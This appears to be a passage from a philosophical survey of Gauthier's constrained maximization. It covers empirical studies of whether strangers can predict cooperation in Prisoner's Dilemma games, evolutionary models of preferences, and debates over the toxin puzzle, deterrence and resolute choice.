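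Frank's best reply is that the feeling and its sign have the same cause. If guilt produces both the blush and the honest behaviour, a mutation that removes guilt also removes the blush, so the mutant doesn't pass for honest. This is a good answer as long as people can't produce the sign in some other way. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that if faking is difficult, selection will favour any mutation that makes it easier. They think a continuing contest between deceivers and sceptical observers could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. Binmore (2006) groups Frank with Gauthier as writers who believed that people can reliably signal how they will choose, and complains that others keep reviving arguments he had thought were dead.

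Suppose cooperators can expose mimics by looking more closely, but doing so lowers their payoff by another 0.25. By the same calculation as before, a closer look is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the people with honest faces are mimics. If only 5 per cent are, a cooperator does better to accept an occasional loss. Mimics can therefore survive because they are too rare to be worth looking for. A test that lowered the payoff by less would reduce their number but not eliminate them.

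A signal can also stay reliable if faking it lowers a mimic's payoff enough. In the population of cooperators and mimics, the mimics' advantage is 1, so the advantage disappears if the signal lowers their payoff by at least 1 more than it lowers cooperators' payoff. In three experiments with more than 2,200 participants, the Czech research group LEVYNA tested whether costly signals distinguish cooperators from selfish people. When participants had to decide quickly, costly signals distinguished the two groups more clearly.

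Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When it's Good to Feel Bad*, apply the idea to apologies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where even cooperators sometimes defect by mistake. In their models, guilt either makes an apology easier to trust or lowers the apologizer's payoff, and guilty players compete with others who apologize insincerely and keep defecting. Lowering the payoff can make insincere apologies unprofitable. For example, if each apology subtracts *g*, someone who defects and apologizes in every round gets 3 − *g* each time, which is less than the 2 from cooperating when *g* is above 1. A cooperator who defects by mistake in one round out of ten loses *g* only a tenth as often. This works because the game is repeated, whereas the early farmer, who is about to leave for Florida, would have to apologize only once.

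Freedom to choose partners gives some protection too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* credits the economist Gordon Tullock with pointing out that people can leave an exploiter and look for someone better, which gives everyone a reason to advertise their cooperativeness. But mimics have the same reason to advertise it, and leaving comes too late if a mimic needs to fool someone only once.

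### Can strangers predict each other's choices?

Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. In their experiment, 99 students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were the farmers' payoffs in dollars. The students could discuss the game and make non-binding promises. Each then predicted what the others would do, and the predictions were better than chance. Jeannette Brosig reported a similar result in 2002, as did Lawrence Reed and colleagues in 2012. Reed's group also found that people who smiled while promising to cooperate kept the promise more often than those who showed contempt.

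Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more studies and combined the results of all six. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio: the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator, divided by the odds that he predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions contain no information. This is a better measure than the percentage of correct guesses, because where most people cooperate, anyone can score well by always guessing "cooperate". In all six studies, the players knew about the game before they talked.

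| Study | Participants | Contact before the game | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 30 minutes, in threes | better than chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | odds ratio 2.58 |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 10 minutes, in pairs | better than chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | odds ratio 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | odds ratio 2.19 |
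| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | odds ratio 4.00 |

The first of the new studies found no ability to predict cooperation. The third found the strongest ability, but its players learned afterwards what their partners had done, so they may have had more reason to worry about their reputations. The six studies combined give an odds ratio of 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), but results vary so much between studies that this average is only a rough guide. Players also predicted cooperation too often.

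Manson and colleagues ran the experiment without telling the students beforehand that they would play a game. They recorded 105 students, who had never met, making small talk for ten minutes in groups of three, and then explained the game, in which the payoffs were three times the farmers' payoffs in dollars. The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their choices. They guessed correctly what their partners had done 109 times out of 206. Given how often they cooperated and how often they guessed cooperation, they would have been right about 108 times by chance, and always guessing "cooperate" would have been right 136 times.

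The students seem to have judged others by themselves, since 87 per cent of their guesses about a partner matched their own choice towards that partner. They also had a weakness that a mimic could exploit. After allowing for the guesser's own choice, Manson and colleagues found that students expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a test of psychopathic traits. In fact, high scorers were less likely to cooperate with people who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common.

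Outsiders who watched the recordings did slightly better. Those who didn't know about the game while watching got 228 of 409 guesses right. Chance would have given about 210, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. Those who knew what they would have to predict got 213 of 411 right, compared with about 207 by chance.

Other experiments with unannounced games have been more encouraging. David DeSteno and colleagues found that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's behaviour better than strangers who had chatted online. They also linked four gestures to less generous behaviour: crossing one's arms, leaning back, touching one's hands and touching one's face. Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures in their own recordings and found no relation to who defected.

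The announced games are closer to Gauthier's argument, because his farmers know what they are discussing and the late farmer has to judge whether an assurance is sincere. Small talk gives him no assurance to judge. Strangers' failure to predict each other after talking about something else for ten minutes is therefore not a serious problem for Gauthier. It is more of a problem for the idea that an honest disposition shows in a person's face whatever she is talking about.

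### How translucent are people?

The combined result suggests that people are translucent, but much less so than Gauthier needs. Suppose a cooperator trusts 80 per cent of other cooperators, or odds of 4 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.19, her odds of trusting a defector are 4/2.19, or about 1.83 to 1, so she trusts about 65 per cent of defectors. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.65, then *p*/*q* is about 1.2. Constraint has the higher expected utility only if this ratio is above 2, even when almost everyone else is a constrained maximizer, and above 3 when half of them are. The estimate of *p* is also generous, because two cooperators both cooperate only if each trusts the other.

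A more suspicious cooperator does a little better by this measure. If she trusts only 30 per cent of cooperators, she trusts about 16 per cent of defectors, a ratio of 1.8. At the accuracy in Sparks and colleagues' third study, a cooperator who trusts 80 per cent of other cooperators also trusts half of all defectors, a ratio of 1.6. The odds ratio would have to be 6 to raise this ratio to 2 with *p* at 0.8.

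These figures come from strangers who had talked for half an hour at most. Hume's farmers have been neighbours for years and presumably know each other better, but the evidence on acquaintances is thin. In Brosig's data, players who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly, but there were very few of them. In Sparks and colleagues' first study, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. The studies also left out players who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them. Including these players would have raised the measured accuracy, though an honest defector is no threat to a constrained maximizer.

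People can also learn about each other from what they do. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that infer one another's preferences from their choices. Its "Bayesian Reciprocator" values its own payoff plus the payoff of each other agent, weighted by the probability that the other agent is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It will give up 1 so that another agent gains 3 if this probability is above one-third. The probability starts at one-half, so the Reciprocator begins by giving. If a partner keeps everything without provocation, the Reciprocator concludes that the partner is probably selfish, but if the partner does so after the Reciprocator has kept everything, it allows that the partner may be reciprocating.

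These agents outcompeted selfish agents and simpler reciprocators such as tit for tat in a wide range of conditions. They ignore the payoff of an agent they know to be unconditionally altruistic, which makes them resemble Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. But their success depends on playing repeatedly or being observed by others. If nobody has seen a person's earlier choices, her partner has to judge her by her face and her promises.

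Some cooperation between strangers may not depend on readable dispositions. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that it comes from uncertainty about whether two people will meet again. Suppose a partner starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, always cooperating yields 20, while always defecting yields 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. Mistaking a ten-round relationship for a single meeting therefore reduces the payoff by 8, while the opposite mistake reduces it by only 1. Cooperating is better unless the chance of a single meeting is above eight-ninths. In their simulations, selection produced agents that cooperated even when they had evidence that an interaction would not be repeated.

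An early farmer with such instincts might return her neighbour's help because she never quite believes that she is leaving for good. Her neighbour could count on this without reading her character if he knew that most people were like her. Such instincts could also explain cooperation in a one-shot experiment, so such cooperation is weak evidence that the players have the kind of conscience Frank described.

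### Selection among preferences

Frank asks which preferences a person should want, while evolutionary theorists ask which preferences selection would leave people with. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to answer the second question, known as the indirect evolutionary approach. People choose what they prefer, but selection depends only on the material payoffs that result. For example, a farmer's guilt affects whether she returns help, but only the harvest affects how many descendants or imitators she has.

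Güth and Yaari used the approach to explain reciprocity, assuming that people can see each other's preferences. In the farmer example, the late farmer then helps early farmers who have a conscience, so conscience spreads. If he can't see who has one, he has to treat all early farmers alike, and those without a conscience do better whenever he helps. Conscience then dies out, and he stops helping.

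Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalized this contrast in 2007. In their model, people can have any preferences over the outcomes of a two-person game and are matched at random. If people see each other's preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way for everyone to play would give people a higher average payoff. If they can't see them at all, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out joint defection in the first case and joint cooperation in the second.

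When preferences are visible, joint defection is unstable because newcomers can defect against the existing population and cooperate with each other. A newcomer gets 1 against the existing population, as its members do against each other, and 2 against another newcomer. Even a small chance of recognition is enough, because if each newcomer recognizes another with probability *o* and cooperates only then, two newcomers average 1 + *o*. But when preferences are only slightly translucent, joint cooperation isn't stable either, because a defector can usually go unnoticed.

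Arthur Robson had studied a similar newcomer in 1990, whose method he called a "secret handshake". She gives a signal that nobody else uses, cooperates with anyone who gives it back, and otherwise behaves like everyone else. In Hi-Lo, this can move a population permanently from Low to High. Someone who gave the signal and then chose Low would get 0, so nobody gains by faking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who gives the signal and then defects against a cooperator gets 3, so cooperation spreads until such people appear and then collapses.

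Robson disagrees with Dekel's group about the Prisoner's Dilemma because their models make different assumptions about mimicry. In Robson's model, people see a signal that anyone can copy, whereas in the Dekel group's model they see each other's preferences directly, so a defector can't pass as a cooperator. Frank's theory falls between the two, since he thought the signs of emotion were hard, but not impossible, to copy.

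Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that a player gains from having at least a little of almost any distortion in preferences, provided others can see it. This holds in almost every game with smoothly varying choices, such as how much to produce or what price to charge. Selection therefore doesn't leave a population of people who maximize only their material payoffs. The result extends to some cases in which others see preferences imperfectly.

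The duopoly in which owners pay managers for sales shows why. Suppose one manager has a small bias, worth 0.3 per unit, towards selling more. If the rival doesn't know about the bias, the biased firm makes 10.15 units instead of 10 and its profit drops from 100 to about 99.98. If the rival does know, the biased firm makes 10.2 units, the rival cuts back to 9.9, and the biased firm's profit rises to 100.98. Near the most profitable output, a small mistake barely reduces profit, but the rival's response to it adds about 1. In the farmers' game, players can't adjust their choices by small amounts, so guilt worth 0.3 would change nothing, because cheating would still be worth 2.7.

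This result is compatible with the finding that visible preferences lead to efficient outcomes, because the two theories allow different mutants. When both firms have a bias of 6, neither can gain by changing its bias, yet each earns 72 when it could have earned 112.50 by sharing the best joint output. Selection among sales biases can only make a firm more or less aggressive towards everybody. If it could also produce managers who held back when they recognized their own kind, these managers would earn more and the inefficient outcome would not last. Which theory applies to people depends on how finely selection can shape their preferences, and this can't be determined from either theory.

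A moral preference may therefore survive selection without making anyone better off. Avataneo, Norman and Persico reach a similar conclusion about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five "moral foundations" that some psychologists use to describe moral judgement. They treat each foundation as a change to the payoffs in a two-player, two-choice game. All five are evolutionarily stable, but only some give a population higher payoffs than the ordinary equilibrium would.

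### Meeting one's own kind

All these models match people at random. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull dropped that assumption in 2013 but kept everyone's preferences private. Their index of assortativity measures how much people tend to meet their own kind. In a population of cooperators and defectors, it is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when everyone meets only their own kind. Relatives often share a disposition, as do people from the same village, school or religion, so the index can be well above 0 even if nobody can tell what anyone else's disposition is.

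The preferences that Alger and Weibull found to be stable belong to an agent they called *Homo moralis*. She gives a weight of 1 − *κ* to the payoff she expects from an act, and a weight of *κ* to the payoff she would get if everyone acted the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if her partner cooperates, she compares:

Cooperating: 2(1 − *κ*) + 2*κ* = 2

Defecting: 3(1 − *κ*) + 1*κ* = 3 − 2*κ*

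She cooperates when *κ* is above one-half. Selection favours a *κ* equal to the index of assortativity, so cooperation lasts if the index is above one-half. When people meet at random, the index is 0, so selection favours a *κ* of 0, and she cares only about her own payoff. This agrees with what Dekel's group found for hidden preferences.

One-half is hard to reach. If children copy the disposition of one parent at random, full siblings only just reach it. Choosing partners by their looks is unlikely to be enough. In the example based on Sparks and colleagues' combined result, a cooperator trusts other cooperators only about 15 percentage points more often than she trusts defectors. Shared rules may sort people better than first impressions do. Khan argues in *A commitment account of norm externalisation* that people experience some norms as binding on everyone because this commits them in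 a way that brings cooperators together.

Unlike Gauthier's and Danielson's conditional cooperators, *Homo moralis* may cooperate even when she knows that her partner will defect. Cooperating with such a partner is worth 2*κ* to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if *κ* is above one-half. She does well because she seldom meets such a partner. If people met at random, she would still cooperate, and defectors would do better than she did.

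## If a disposition is worth having, is it rational to act on it?

Upbringing or selection may give the early farmer a disposition to return help, and her neighbour helps in her field because she has it. But once he has helped her, she would still get more by staying at home (3) than by returning the help (2).

Gauthier thought it rational for her to help. In *Morals by agreement* he counted an act as rational if it expressed a disposition the agent benefits from having, even if she knew that another act would benefit her more. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) calls the assumption behind this view the Inheritance Principle: if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, then so are her choices.

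Sobel had refused in 1975 to fault maximizing just because maximizers might choose another disposition. He noted that Gauthier's complaint concerns the bad effects of being a maximizer, whereas a criticism of maximization itself would have to concern what it requires of people. Sobel offered an example of such a criticism. Utility theory assumes that if someone prefers C to B and B to A, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Sobel imagined a person who prefers B to the lottery when C's chance is below one-half, and otherwise prefers the lottery. No lottery is as good to her as B without being better, yet her preferences seem reasonable. If they are, utility theory is too demanding, regardless of how well the people who follow it fare.

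Sobel's later example, in which only people who don't want wealth ever gain it, relies on the same distinction. Sobel held that a preference is rational if it would survive exhaustive reflection on its object, leaving aside the consequences of having the preference. He held the same view about beliefs, where it is hard to disagree with. If believing that the earth is flat made people happy, that would be a reason to acquire the belief, but not evidence that it is true.

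In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier denied that acts are like beliefs in this respect. A belief is supposed to be true, and its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. An opponent might say that acts are similarly supposed to make the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier saw no reason to judge ways of deliberating only by whether they produce such acts, because how a person deliberates also affects which acts are open to her. The early farmer, for example, can sincerely assure her neighbour of help only because of how she will deliberate later.

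Darwall traces the disagreement to where each side starts. Parfit starts with an aim, such as making one's life go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so good dispositions need not lead to good acts. Gauthier starts with an ideally rational person and asks what she would do. Darwall compares Parfit's approach to that of moral philosophers who judge acts by their consequences. These philosophers can accept that love and friendship require people not to aim constantly at the best results, and still hold that an act done out of friendship is sometimes wrong. Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position, because the reason Gauthier is attracted to utility maximization threatens his attack on it. If the farmer's disposition matters only because it serves her aim, it is hard to see why her acts should not be judged directly by the same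 aim.

### Three versions of Gauthier's principle

Parfit found three versions of the principle that Gauthier held or could have held. Under the earliest, it is rational for an agent to act on a disposition if she acquired it because she reasonably believed that it would make her life go better. The captive on Parfit's island became a threat-ignorer for this reason, so it would be rational for him to refuse the coconut even though he knows that the bomb will kill him. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved."

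Gauthier later required the agent to have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made her life go better. A captive whose disposition is about to kill him usually has no such reason, so Parfit changed the story. Suppose the captive would have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that would have proved fatal. The disposition has then been good for him overall, even if it kills him today. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised principle still implies that it is rational to refuse and die. Parfit could see some appeal in keeping a promise that had once benefited the agent, but none in ignoring a threat because the disposition to do so had once benefited him.

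Parfit argued that if nothing stops the captive except his own dispositions and desires, it can still be true that he ought to hand over the coconut. So it doesn't help to say that he may be unable to overcome his disposition. Gauthier himself had denied that being rational limits what a person can do in the way that weakness does.

The natural repair is to require that the disposition be good for the agent when she acts. This gives a sensible answer on the island, but it doesn't give Gauthier the answer he wants in Hume's valley. The early farmer's trustworthiness benefits her while her neighbour is deciding whether to help her. Once he has helped, it is only a burden, because she is leaving for Florida and no future agreement depends on it. She would do better to lose it for a week, so the repaired principle no longer makes it rational for her to help him.

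Parfit thought even this version was too generous, and borrowed a case from Schelling to show why. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can now see that threats are useless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Being in this state is good for him at the time, so Gauthier's principle implies that these acts are rational.

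Gauthier accepted that the man's crazy acts are rational, because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows how it works. In that case the acts achieve nothing, but Gauthier's principle still implies that they are rational. As Parfit pointed out, even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims.

This is a convincing counterexample to the general principle that it is rational to act on any disposition that is rational to have. Gauthier could narrow the principle to dispositions that a person can adopt by deliberation alone. The farmer could adopt hers this way, whereas the man needed a drug. But both dispositions are worth having because of their effect on someone else, so Gauthier would have to explain why it matters how a person acquired them.

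### Recommending a rival theory

Gauthier at first tried to derive his theory of rationality from the standard one, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. Changing one's conception of rationality can be such an act, and Gauthier thought people would do better if they adopted his. In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the two theories are incompatible. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, Gauthier cannot support his own theory by showing that believing it would be rational under the standard one.

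Gauthier then dropped the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that people would do better if they accepted his own theory. Parfit replied that this is a practical reason to acquire a belief but does not show that the belief is true. Gauthier had conceded this in an example about a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. Parfit imagined the demon rewarding the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

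Parfit also did not think that people have to accept Gauthier's theory to get the benefits of being trustworthy. A farmer who holds the standard theory has every reason to become trustworthy if she can, since that is the best act open to her. The two theories disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she returns the help. But Parfit had to accept that nobody in her position can do everything the standard theory counts as rational, because she will either become trustworthy and then irrationally return the help, or irrationally fail to become trustworthy.

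Dean thought that Gauthier could escape Kagan's dilemma, because straightforward and constrained maximization give the same advice wherever other people's behaviour is fixed. If it is fixed when someone chooses between the two dispositions, the standard theory can be right about that choice without being right about every choice. Dean's argument depends on other people's dispositions staying the same, an assumption Sobel had questioned.

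Dean's more promising idea was to separate a theory's aim from its policy. The aim might be for the agent to get as much utility as possible, and the policy is how she chooses her acts. If the farmer would get more utility as a constrained maximizer, then constrained maximization is a better policy for this aim than maximizing with every act, which people tend to assume the aim requires. There is then only one theory, so nobody has to use a theory to argue for its rival. Dean also thought it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because the situation arises.

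This explains how someone can care only about her own utility and still have a principled reason to return the help. It won't persuade Parfit, who can ask why the farmer should judge the act by the policy instead of directly by her aim. She knows that staying at home would serve her aim better as surely as she knows that the policy was a good one.

### The toxin puzzle

If Parfit is right, the farmer must become disposed to do something she thinks irrational. This may be difficult, and a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983 suggests it may even be impossible. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. An excellent brain scanner will check her intention at midnight. If she has it, the money will be in her account tomorrow morning, and she can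 keep it without drinking the toxin.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning. By tomorrow afternoon the agent will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference to that. She therefore knows tonight that she will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. Nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do, so she can't form the intention to drink and can't win the money.

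Like the early farmer, she gets any benefit before she has to act. But nobody else is relying on her to drink, so the puzzle tests Gauthier's view without support from any feeling that she owes a neighbour something. One might say that she owes it to herself to drink, because she made herself a promise when she formed the intention. Levy answers that a promise made purely for gain could bind her only through her own interests, which now favour pouring the toxin away.

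Gauthier thought she should drink it. Suppose the billionaire would also pay someone who spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with this for a million dollars. Gauthier argued that if the money is worth a miserable night followed by a day's illness, it must be even better to decide to drink and skip the night on the couch.

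The comparison shows that making up one's mind to drink would be worthwhile, if one could do it. It shows less about whether to drink, because a person strapped to a couch doesn't decide to drink. Gauthier expected this reply and thought it exposed the weakness of the standard theory, on which a rational person has to find a way around her own rationality to get the money.

Gauthier compared forming the intention and drinking, which brings a million dollars and a day's illness, with doing neither. The first is plainly better. Levy objects that this comparison doesn't rule out "rational irrationality", in which forming the intention is rational and acting on it is not. Someone who formed the intention and then changed her mind would have the money without the illness. Gauthier answered that nobody can plan this combination, because a person who plans not to drink does not intend to drink.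 That is true at midnight, but by the afternoon the only choice left to her is whether to drink.

### Deterrence

Drinking the toxin costs a day's illness, which may make it easy to admire the person who goes through with it. It is harder to admire when the intention is a threat. Suppose that a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and that retaliation would do nobody any good once the attack had come. Let peace be worth 100 to its leader, an attack without retaliation 10, and an attack with retaliation 0. Without the intention, there is an even chance of attack:

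0.5(100) + 0.5(10) = 55

With it, the chance falls to 1 per cent:

0.99(100) + 0.01(0) = 99

The leader has an excellent reason to form the intention to retaliate. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating gets her 0 and holding back gets her 10.

In 1984 Gauthier argued that she should retaliate. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that because having the intention maximizes utility, the intention is rational, and so is carrying it out. David Lewis rejected this step from intention to act in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), where he judged forming the intention today separately from retaliating tomorrow. Gauthier had argued that someone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis answered that opposite judgements are consistent if they are about different things. Parfit added that the policy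 doesn't require the act, because deterrence works through the intention and retaliation is only an unwelcome side effect of having it.

Lewis seems right that the two judgements are consistent, and his view doesn't require him to defend a pointless massacre. But he still needs to explain how a leader who agrees with him could form the intention, given Kavka's doubts about the toxin. Lewis noted that an intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so to give herself the intention, she might have to give herself a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then fulfil one of her desires, but he thought this would make it rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would not fit with her other desires.

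The paradox also has a moral form. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, observed that an intention to retaliate can seem evil if retaliation would be wrong, yet may prevent serious offences without harming anyone. Lewis called officers who have formed such an intention a strange mixture of good and evil, because they have done what best protects their country but are ready to kill vast numbers of people for nothing. He saw no need for a single verdict on the whole person unless there is a Last Judgement. He also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised, and that philosophers who suggested otherwise were doing mischief.

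### Gauthier's second theory

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defence of deterrence and was looking for a theory that would make it rational to return help but not to carry out every useful threat. He could not simply say that people should always do what they sincerely said they would. A woman might promise to meet a friend tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If her friend would hardly mind, it is surely rational for her to break the promise.

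One might therefore excuse people from keeping assurances that they were mistaken to give. But suppose a buyer offers $100 for something when she should have known that the owner would sell it for $50. If she thought she could keep her money once she discovered her mistake, sellers who knew this could not rely on her offers. She would then lose purchases that were well worth making, even at $100.

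Gauthier proposed that it is rational for an agent to keep an assurance if she expects to end up better off by keeping it than if she had never given it. Otherwise the assurance has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best from then on. On this view, the buyer should pay if the object is worth more than $100 to her, and the friend who needs to prepare for her interview should stay at home.

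Threats come out differently. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The farmer at the far end decides to stop contributing, because he knows that his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she has to. She threatens to let it fall into ruin. Say that shared upkeep is worth 2 to her, doing all the work 1 and a ruined lane 0. If he ignores the threat, carrying it out gets her 0, and she would have had 1 if she had never made it. The following table applies the test to this threat and to the earlier cases, counting the million dollars as 100 and the day's illness as a loss of 1:

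| | Never committed | Keeps the commitment | Breaks it | Rational to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returning a neighbour's help** | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| **Drinking the toxin** | 0 | 99 | 100 | Yes |
| **Carrying out the failed threat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Gauthier treats these cases differently because a threatener whose threat fails learns that she was wrong to think making it was her best course. The early farmer learns no such thing when her neighbour finishes his week in her field, since her assurance had the effect she wanted.

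But an assurance can also turn out badly. Gauthier imagined a harvest in which exchanging help will be worth 8 to the early farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The expected value of the exchange to her is 0.8(8) + 0.2(0) = 6.4, so she would like to promise her help. If she is then unlucky, keeping the promise gives her 0, and she would have had 5 if she had never made it, so under the test she need not keep it. Her neighbour would get 10 if she were certain to help, but his expected value is only 0.8(10) + 0.2(0) = 8 if she helps just when she is lucky. He can get 9 by harvesting alone, so he will exchange help only if she promises it without exceptions, and she can't sincerely do that.

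### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier avoided this problem by letting people commit themselves to policies. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may lose it money, even after counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy earns more than that retaliation loses, the firm is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy, and it is rational to retaliate. The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose the uncertain harvest is repeated every year for ten years. Exchanging help every time brings the early farmer a total of 64 on average, and harvesting alone brings her 50. If the first year turns out badly, she can still expect 0 + 9(6.4) = 57.6 by keeping to her policy, which is more than 50, so she should keep her promise.

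Even with a policy, her promises are not quite unconditional. If three of the first nine years are bad, she will have 48 going into the tenth. If that year is bad too and she keeps her promise, she still has 48, less than the 50 she would have had without the policy, so under Gauthier's test she need not keep it. A neighbour who has counted the bad years has no reason to rely on her that year.

Gauthier called a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the threatener. A policy can't justify such a threat, because no earlier gains could make up for the loss. A rational leader would therefore not carry it out, and because she knows this, she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier also suspected that fully rational people might have no use for threats at all, since it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting them.

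This theory fits what many people think about promises and threats, but it has a serious drawback. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that people who follow it avoid an unlikely disaster but expose themselves to a much likelier one. With the payoffs above, a leader who can't sincerely threaten to retaliate expects 55 when she could have expected 99. If a theory of rationality should help people achieve their aims, as Gauthier believed, this counts in favour of the theory he had abandoned. Gauthier admitted that he could not fully meet his own standard. A course of action that looks best before a threat is made can look disastrous after the threat fails, and he concluded that no account of a person's reasons could make her acts look best from both points of view.

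MacIntosh also argues that the theory is incoherent. A leader who can't simply decide to retaliate might arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to. The theory seems to require this because it would benefit her, but it would also give her an intention that the theory condemns. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because someone who agrees with Lewis can say that it is rational to arrange the brainwashing and irrational to retaliate. It is harder for Gauthier to answer, because he had tried to avoid that kind of reply.

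### Dropping a disposition that has done its work

Another of MacIntosh's objections applies to both of Gauthier's theories. By Gauthier's test, it is rational to have whichever disposition serves one best. A disposition to return help serves the early farmer best until her neighbour helps her, but afterwards a disposition to maximize does. She should therefore change back to maximizing before she has to help him in return. Her neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help her. Gauthier suggested in a letter to MacIntosh that a farmer who would change back doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but doubted that a way of deliberating could by itself stop her from changing back while she still wanted the same things.

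In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh had turned this into a dilemma. If the farmer can revoke her disposition, she should drop it as soon as she has received help. If she can't, it moves her like a reflex or a hypnotic suggestion, and it is hard to see how she returns the help voluntarily. At most, she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally. This is close to Parfit's conclusion, but Gauthier wanted to show that moral conduct is both free and rational.

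McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, tried to show that a person can carry out a plan freely and without going against her preferences. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and later acts on it. Judging by outcomes alone, the early farmer would still rather have her neighbour's help for nothing than exchange help. But her preferences between acts can depend on the context, and after she has resolved to return the help, she prefers returning it. McClennen therefore thought it perhaps misleading to call her a constrained maximizer, because she maximizes her preferences for the acts open to her, though not her preferences for outcomes taken separately. On his account, she does this for her own sake and not for the good of the pair.

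This is a believable account of how people keep to plans, and it makes returning help voluntary. But McClennen has to defend preferences that change with the context. Psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented many such preferences that look like mistakes, and he acknowledged that most writers would disagree with him. He argued that these preferences are sometimes useful, and hence rational. Sobel would deny that their usefulness makes them rational. MacIntosh asks why the farmer should keep to her resolution if she still wants the outcome she would get by breaking it.

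### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh proposes that a rational agent should revise her preferences as a whole. Before her neighbour decides, the early farmer comes to care more about returning help to people like him than about saving herself a week's work. Her new preference is like the extra value Sobel's maximizers could place on keeping an agreement. She does what she most wants at each point, changing her preferences because that serves her original ones and later returning the help because that serves her new ones.

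This deals with the dilemma. Nothing forces the farmer to help, and she has no reason to change back once her neighbour has finished, because she now judges by her new preferences. MacIntosh distinguishes the proposal from the implanted desire that Lewis considered, which would clash with everything else the agent wants. Here the overall balance of her preferences has changed. The proposal also bears on Sobel's worry about constrained maximizers who wait for one another. MacIntosh's agents want to cooperate with anyone who shares their preference, so neither has to find out first what the other will do.

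Gauthier would have to give up a good deal to accept MacIntosh's account. He wanted to show that people can rationally act against their preferences, and under it nobody does so.

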